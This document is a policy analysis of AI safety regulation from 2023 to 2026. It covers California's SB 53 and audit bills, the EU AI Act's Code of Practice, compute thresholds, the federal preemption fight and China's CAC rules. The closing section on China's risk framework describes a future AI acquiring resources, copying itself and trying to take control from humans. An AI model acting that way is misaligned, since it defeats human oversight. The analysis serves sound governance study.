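California addressed AI auditors themselves in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which date from 2025. As Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan first proposed it, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing any audit required by state law, let people report auditors' misconduct, and limit auditors' financial ties to the companies they examine. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a proposal to let private expert bodies licensed by the state certify AI models. An early version would have given developers of certified models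 some protection in court if somebody sued over harm from the model.

Neither proposal originally required developers to hire an auditor. Under any audit duty, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and both proposals address that problem. Legal protection makes it worse, because developers would have a reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

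The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, when almost no transition plans existed. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open models.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), reduce the serious risks they identify, protect the models, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The act presumes that models above a compute threshold carry this risk.

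The act gives little detail on how to do any of this. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies it in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the safety and security chapter writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. It normally has to use independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find qualified ones. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

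The Californian and European systems differ in who can read companies' frameworks and model reports. SB 53 requires companies to publish them on their websites, where journalists and rivals can examine them. Under the Code, companies send the full documents to the regulator and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. The European regulator sees more than the public does in California, but outsiders have less to check than they do under SB 53.

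OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed while warning that the EU's rules could slow Europe's use of AI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said other parts would harm innovation. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

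The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to order a company to reduce a risk, and to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The power to withdraw a model brings the EU closer than any American state to what SB 1047 proposed. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

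### Compliance so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force, and California's attorney general is not publicly known to have brought a case under it. The European Commission is also not known to have fined a provider of a general-purpose model, though it has had the power to do so for only four months.

Companies have produced compliance documents. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It is harder to establish whether companies follow these documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cyber operations. The group argued that, for a model with that rating, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions,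 and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

The accusation depended on the law, because breaking a voluntary framework had previously carried no penalty of this kind. It also showed a weakness of letting companies write the rules that bind them. A vague framework is easier to obey, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what companies must promise in theirs.

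Official annual reports are not required until 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start reporting on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers. Both reports will contain only anonymous, combined information, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which company had them.

### Whether published plans change anything

Critics of SB 53, including Edwards (2025) in *California’s newly signed AI law*, think it leaves out the most important part because companies must disclose their safety practices but need not test their models. A company could publish a framework with low standards, meet them, and legally release a dangerous model. It could also rewrite an inconvenient framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The leading developers were already publishing such documents, so on this view the law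 changed very little.

Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 contains the main argument for requiring safety frameworks that companies already publish. As models become more powerful, competing companies will be tempted to cut back on safety work and disclose less about it. A legal duty removes the advantage of doing so, at least for disclosure. The law would then be valuable because it prevents a decline. The legislature added that existing reports were too inconsistent for the public to rely on.

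The reply is fairly convincing about disclosure but less so about safety. A company can still lower its standards if it does so openly, though it has to explain the change, and customers, employees or legislators might react. The maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and it is negligible for the largest developers. Any deterrent would have to come mainly from embarrassment and from plaintiffs using a proven violation in lawsuits against the company. Both depend on someone discovering the violation, which under the state laws mostly means a whistleblower until Illinois begins to require auditors in 2028.

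## Compute thresholds in US, EU and state rules, 2023–2026

Since 2023, laws aimed at the most capable models have mostly defined them by the amount of computation used in training. Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 all set a compute threshold and place extra duties on developers that cross it. Of the four camps, only the halt camp made such thresholds one of its main requests.

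### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers mainly care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that until someone has trained and tested it. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities could not easily require the tests that reveal them. Before training starts, however, developers know roughly how much computation they plan to use, and SB 53 relies on this. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it covers anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

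A model's capability also rises roughly with its training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models predict text steadily better as training compute grows, provided that the model and its data grow too. Regulators can therefore use compute as a rough guide to which models to check first, but not to determine when a model could help someone build a weapon.

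Large training runs are also expensive, so a threshold spares small companies. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms (Federal Register, 2024).

For the kind of model behind most chatbots, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

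Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but reaches only a little over a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Doubling both its parameters and its training data would quadruple the computation to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds.

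The hardware provides a second estimate. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 16,000 H100s would finish the example in about 66 days and would take six months to reach 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates of the training run could check a developer's figure.

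For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller number gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger number would give a result 18 times too high and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

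### What crossing the line requires

The table gives each threshold, any further test, and the main duties. The last row is a bill in Congress.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Further test | Main duties | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
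| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can add or exempt models | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Reasonable care, safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for most duties | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
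| New York RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026 | 10²⁶ | Same revenue test as California | Safety framework, incident reports, disclosure of owners | Legally binding, starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Follows the California and New York pattern | Main duties fall on large developers | Similar to California's, plus annual audits | Legally binding, mostly starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
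| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending, in two tiers | Reports for all, then audits, then continuing outside assessment | Proposed |

The Biden order's threshold for biological models was a thousandth of its general one. Such models are small and specialised, so a threshold designed for chatbots would miss them. The order also covered computing clusters that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

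In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to carry systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model doesn't carry that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users. The exact number therefore matters less than in California, where the law doesn't cover models below 10²⁶. But the EU's lower threshold covers many more models. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

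SB 1047 covered a model only if it passed both the compute test and the cost test, so a fixed cost threshold would exempt larger training runs as computing got cheaper. The two thresholds were close at the prices of the time. On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million hours on an H100, which would cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.43 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the law would no longer cover the model.

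### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models that Biden's order covered. Its September proposal would have replaced this one-time survey with a permanent system.

Every quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS if it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above the limit, within the next six months. BIS would then have given it 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model weights, and its safety test results. For the seven quarters after giving notice, the company would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report. BIS expected the work to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. It planned a separate survey for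 the biological models.

BIS had to justify these requirements under the Defense Production Act as a matter of national defence. It therefore argued that arms manufacturers would build AI models into their equipment, and that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The answers would also show whether the government should stimulate development.

The comment period for BIS's proposed reporting rule ended on 11 October 2024. In mid-November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal. Two months later Trump revoked the order it was based on, and BIS never issued a final version.

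BIS did finish another rule that used the 10²⁶ threshold, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the rule's control on model weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally have refused a licence to export the weights. The Commerce Department repealed the rule in November 2026 without ever enforcing it, though the law firm Pillsbury had warned exporters that the government had five years to pursue violations.

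The US federal government no longer requires developers to report training runs because of their size. The November rule on overseas data centres measures the computing power of the chips, regardless of how much computation goes into any one model.

### Objections and replies

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to catch. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance level had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. DeepSeek-R1's training compute was below even the EU threshold, yet at its release DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's best public reasoning model.

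Defenders of thresholds reply that the leading developers also benefit from better algorithms and keep using more compute, so the most capable models stay above the threshold. This is a good argument for using thresholds to discover new dangers, which will probably appear in the largest models first. It is less convincing for known dangers, because once a model a tenth of the size can help with a cyberattack, its developer may still have no duties.

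Some small models may be dangerous from the start, which was Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. The Biden order's lower threshold for biological models partly met this objection, but SB 53 has no such threshold. The FRONTIER Act would cover only models designed for general use, so a specialised biological model would be exempt however much compute it took to train.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation when it answers, an approach made widely known by OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. Training thresholds don't count this computation. However, companies teach models to reason at length mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem, and SB 53 counts the computation used in that stage along with the original training.

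Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, is harder to deal with because the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The preamble to the EU's act says that compute used to generate artificial training data counts towards the total. New York's original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. SB 53 counts compute used for later changes to an existing model, but doesn't mention training a new model on another model's answers.

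All of these rules depend on compute figures that companies rarely publish. Outsiders have to estimate the compute behind most leading models from clues such as the number of chips, and can be wrong by a factor of two or more. A government can solve this by demanding the figures, as the EU does and as BIS proposed to do. SB 53 does not require developers to publish them, so California depends on companies to recognise that the law applies to them. This hardly matters for the largest developers, which are well known, but it could matter for a company near the threshold.

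Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for current thresholds to work. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. The objections above are much more damaging to a law that relies on compute alone than to one that uses it as a first filter.

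Governments can measure a model's capabilities directly instead of counting training operations, as Trump's order of June 2026 does for cyber abilities. But because the order's method is classified, a company can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify. That uncertainty is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be much harder to defend in a law with large fines.

Regular updates to the thresholds could also help. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to keep the state's definitions up to date with the frontier. Only the legislature can adopt those changes.

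### From counting operations to counting money

Since SB 1047, American lawmakers have increasingly combined the compute threshold with a financial test. SB 1047 used the cost of training the model, while SB 53 uses the company's revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no product could therefore have met the cost test in SB 1047 but would be exempt from most of SB 53 until it had enough revenue. Newsom's experts had considered compute the most attractive cost-based test for the time being, and advised combining it with others.

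The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would use both revenue and spending. It has three tiers:

- Any developer that has started training a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department, and hire an independent auditor every year.
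- A very large developer would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. A licensed outside organisation would also have to assess whether its safeguards were good enough, and report at least every six months.

Each higher tier would include all the duties of the lower tiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill would focus on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

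The spending test has some advantages over a count of operations. It includes research, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so a company can't reduce the total by dividing its work among several smaller models. The middle tier also requires only $50 million in revenue over three years, compared with California's $500 million in one. But a company has to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

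The bill's financial tests would apply in addition to the compute threshold. A company that never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the bill, whatever it spent or earned, so most of the objections about efficiency and distillation would still apply. Those objections would be harder to address because the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The department would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, but those advances make smaller training runs more powerful, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

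LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would regulate what a company does with its models instead of how large the models are.

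A second bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, moves further from counting operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its two tests: the computing used for training must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The first test is still a kind of compute threshold, expressed in dollars. The second would exclude a new model during its first months on the market, when nobody knows much about how it behaves.

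### Agreement or copying

Compute thresholds spread mainly because American lawmakers copied one another. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and the EU chose 10²⁵ soon afterwards. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same number as Biden's order, in August 2024. Aguirre's plan, in March 2025, was the first from any of the camps to request thresholds. By then they were well established, and the other camps never made them one of their main requests.

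The numbers are good evidence of copying. Nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁶ operations, so several American governments are very unlikely to have chosen that figure independently. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count "integer or floating-point operations" and use almost identical sentences to add the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Kill Switch Act repeats SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test, and New York took its $500 million revenue test from California.

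The EU is less likely to have copied its threshold, because the threshold was ten times lower than the US one and the EU's legal system is quite different. European and American officials may have chosen compute thresholds independently, since nobody had a better way to identify powerful models before release. The idea was already familiar to the experts in the 2023 survey, who had on average supported registering large training runs.

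Groups tied to three of the camps later backed at least one of the California bills, but they were supporting a whole bill, in which the threshold only defined who was covered. The halt camp wanted a much stricter rule. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, while every law in the table lets developers train above its threshold if they accept the duties that then apply.

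## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025

While California's legislature was still debating SB 53, the House of Representatives voted to block enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July 2025, and Republican leaders failed to revive it in the annual defence bill that autumn. In December, President Trump sought some of the same results by executive order.

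Preemption would hardly have affected chip controls or CAISI, which are federal. But only state laws require American developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits. When the Senate voted, no governor had yet signed SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois audit law. If the moratorium had passed, the states could still have enacted these laws but probably not enforced them until 2035.

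### A federal standard and a bare moratorium

Congress can replace state rules with federal ones, or it can bar state rules without replacing them. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two precedents. Under the Clean Air Act, states mostly can't set their own emission limits for new vehicles without a federal waiver, but carmakers must still meet the federal limits. The Airline Deregulation Act is closer to a moratorium, because Congress gave up control of fares and routes and barred states from taking it over, though airlines remained under federal safety rules. By contrast, no federal statute required AI developers to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

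A federal standard can also be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from demanding more. The main House bill of 2026 has moved from a ceiling towards a floor.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was too blunt, and called for a federal transparency standard instead. Microsoft and Meta, however, had made the moratorium a top priority, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

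### From ten years to none

The House text covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems," which could include software that ranks job applicants. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The provision was a small part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said in early June that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

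The bill was moving through Congress under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. Provisions in such a bill must mainly concern federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of $500 million in new broadband funding in his version of 5 June, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. A state could in theory refuse the money and regulate anyway. Critics feared the wording also endangered states' shares of the existing $42.45 billion broadband programme.

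In late June, Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. But even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a phrase companies could have used to challenge almost any of them. Blackburn withdrew her support on 30 June. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in proposing to remove the moratorium.

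The Senate approved the amendment to strike the moratorium at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The vote was 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, against. The moratorium was less unpopular than that margin suggests, because Cruz voted against his own plan once he knew he had lost, according to Brodkin's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (2025). Republican leaders also had little reason to fight for it. The full bill passed the Senate only when Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, so losing one more senator over a side issue would have defeated the bill.

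### Who opposed it, and why

State officials opposed the moratorium to defend their own powers. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to drop it because it would have stopped them from enforcing existing state AI laws. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also urged Congress to drop it. Some of these governors, including Sanders, had signed AI laws.

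Child-safety groups worried about chatbots and sexual deepfakes. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Blackburn took up their argument that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. She also spoke for musicians and other performers. Nashville's music industry wanted to keep Tennessee's 2024 law against AI imitations of a person's voice. Consumer groups objected more broadly, and the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) called the provision a gift to the technology industry at everyone else's expense.

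AI safety groups cared most about laws for frontier developers. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the states were the only American governments likely to regulate those companies soon. The Future of Life Institute, which also supported SB 53, opposed the moratorium. Populist Republicans such as Greene, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon distrusted large technology companies, and Greene also objected to the federal government overriding the states. Hawley shared some of the safety groups' concerns, and in 2023 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed licensing and independent oversight for advanced models.

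The Cruz–Blackburn deal was meant to satisfy two of these groups, parents and artists, without giving the others much. It might have worked if Cruz had made the exemptions unconditional, since Blackburn said she objected to the wording. Safety groups would then have lost some of their most useful allies without getting an exemption for laws on catastrophic risk, which nobody had proposed.

### The defence bill

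In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to put preemption into the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Trump endorsed the idea on 18 November, calling for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones. A week later, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also objected.

The defence bill was in some ways a harder route than the tax bill, because it needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democrats, while Republicans could pass the tax bill alone. Supporters had also not agreed on what federal rules, if any, would replace the state laws. Scalise conceded in early December that the bill was the wrong place for preemption, and negotiators left it out of the text they released on 7 December. They also left out the GAIN AI Act's chip restrictions, which Nvidia had opposed, so the industry did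 not get preemption but avoided the restrictions.

### What came of the December order

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order could not repeal state laws, so it directed federal agencies to challenge them in court and put financial pressure on the states.

| Instruction | Deadline | Position on 4 December 2026 |
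|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January, joined a suit against Colorado, later merged into a larger task force |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | No published list is known |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Still missing at the end of September, and none known since |
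| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI output | 11 March 2026 | Draft published for comment in July |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline depends on the missing list |
| Proposal to Congress for a national framework | None | Published 20 March 2026, not enacted |

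The task force got involved in a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a 2024 law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex to avoid unequal results. The order had suggested a different argument, that state laws interfere with interstate commerce.

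No court has ruled on that argument. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows that on 27 April the judge granted a request to pause the case. Colorado cannot enforce the law, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, which xAI has yet to request. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice to consumers. The suit may have helped weaken the law, but ArcaMax reported that legislators were already preparing a third attempt to rewrite it when the Justice Department joined the suit.

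The closest thing to a court test came in Minnesota, where xAI sued on its own over a ban on software that generates fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. The ruling leaves largely open whether federal law overrides state AI laws.

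In the autumn the department merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. The new task force still challenges state laws, which had been the old one's "sole responsibility", but it also coordinates criminal cases and work against foreign misuse of AI. It took over the old task force's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

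The Commerce Department's missing list has held up other parts of the order. The list was supposed to include laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the administration could have tried to apply that description to SB 53. In May, the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that Commerce still had not published the list. Without it, states can't tell which laws would cost them money.

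The order would deny states with "onerous" AI laws a share of the about $21 billion that remained in the $42.45 billion broadband programme after the government had approved every state's construction plan. New Hampshire had received $18.6 million for construction and had nearly $200 million left for other purposes (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The order also told agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

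The threat had an effect before anyone carried it out. Cliff Hayes, who chairs a joint technology committee in Virginia's legislature, said the order had stopped his state from regulating AI in 2026. In October he promised Radio IQ that he would do it in 2027, but would not say what had changed (*Delegate*, 2026). But Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois adopted compulsory audits the following summer. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were passing more AI laws, though usually narrower ones than they had first attempted.

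The Federal Trade Commission offered a different legal theory in a July 2026 draft, arguing that federal law implicitly overrides a state law like Colorado's where the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If courts accepted the commission's argument, it could threaten rules on what AI systems say, but it would matter much less for a duty to publish a safety plan.

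### The argument for one national rule

Developers train a model once and offer it across the country. If California dictates how they build it, people in Texas and Ohio get a model built to rules they had no vote on. If a second state's rules are incompatible with California's, the company must build two models or leave one of the states. Large companies can pay lawyers to deal with conflicting rules, but a start-up may not be able to. Trump summarized the argument as "All you need is one hostile actor" when he signed the order.

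Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in July 2025, with almost 1,000 more proposals pending. The best-known estimate of what such a patchwork could cost concerns privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours federal preemption, calculated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. The figure assumes that every state passes its own law, and most of the AI laws Reason counted are much narrower than a general privacy law.

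The costs of frontier transparency laws look small. The Commerce Department expected its unfinished reporting rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. State safety frameworks and audits would cost more, but the California and New York laws are similar and put most of their duties on large companies. Start-ups have little to fear from these laws. A greater concern for them is a law like Colorado's original one, which also applied to businesses that only used AI to help decide whom to hire.

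A single rule would still be simpler than three similar ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would prefer a federal law. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Supporters of preemption think state laws are already doing damage and that Congress can pass federal rules later. Opponents doubt that it would. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and by mid-2025 its main AI legislation dealt with sexual deepfakes. A moratorium would also have freed companies from state rules, removing one of the industry's best reasons to accept federal ones. These objections are strong against a moratorium alone but much weaker against a federal law that imposes comparable duties.

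### Stopping a bill and passing one

The opponents of the moratorium could win without agreeing on what AI law should contain. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before preempting state laws, but she did not object to preemption in principle. The governors wanted to keep their authority, including the authority to regulate lightly. Safety groups wanted duties for the companies building the most capable models. All of them could support an amendment that deleted the moratorium, but a national standard would have forced them to choose between these aims.

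Opponents of preemption have had much less success at passing bills than at blocking them. Six days after the December order, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had co-sponsored the July amendment, introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending money to carry out the order. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* quotes him calling the order an "illegal power grab." Congress has not passed his bill, although 99 senators had voted five months earlier to let states keep regulating AI.

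In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a federal law that would require safety tests and incident reports, seek international coordination on the pace of AI, and leave state laws in place (summarised in Crowell & Moring's *State AG News*, 2026). Their request is much closer to what the halt and slowdown camps want than anything in the 2025 debate, but it had 14 fewer signatories than the letter from attorneys general opposing the moratorium.

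## China's safety body, risk frameworks and labelling rules, 2023–2026

China's binding rules on chatbots took effect in August 2023, before Biden signed his executive order or any of the transition plans appeared. China has since added rules on labelling and AI companions, and its standards committee has published three editions of a voluntary framework on AI risks. The framework warns that AI might one day try to seize control from humans, which is the halt camp's central fear.

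### Which texts bind

A Chinese rule on AI can be a law, an administrative measure, a framework or a standard. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank highest. Administrative measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also bind companies. Frameworks are only advisory. National standards can be mandatory or recommended. Recommended standards are officially voluntary, but a company that wants the regulator's approval may have to meet them.

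The framework's advice can turn into rules quickly. TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released the first edition in September 2024 and within four months had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the framework with NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

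### Approval before launch

The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023, after regulators significantly revised their first draft, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a model that a company trains and uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and file the results with the CAC. This is called a filing, but it works like a licence because the company waits for the CAC's acceptance before launching. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services.

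In February 2024, TC260 set out what the assessment should contain. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The risks are mostly about content, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, and none is about whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

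Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China therefore had a compulsory check before release almost three years before Trump's order set up a voluntary one. The CAC uses its power over releases mainly to control what chatbots write, while the halt camp wants governments to have this kind of power so they can keep dangerous models from being built.

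### Loss of control in the three frameworks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts loss of control last in its list of risks. It describes a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans. A table at the end pairs each risk with countermeasures. The entry for this risk is a single sentence recommending emergency controls for AI systems in government, infrastructure and other key sectors, but these would do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

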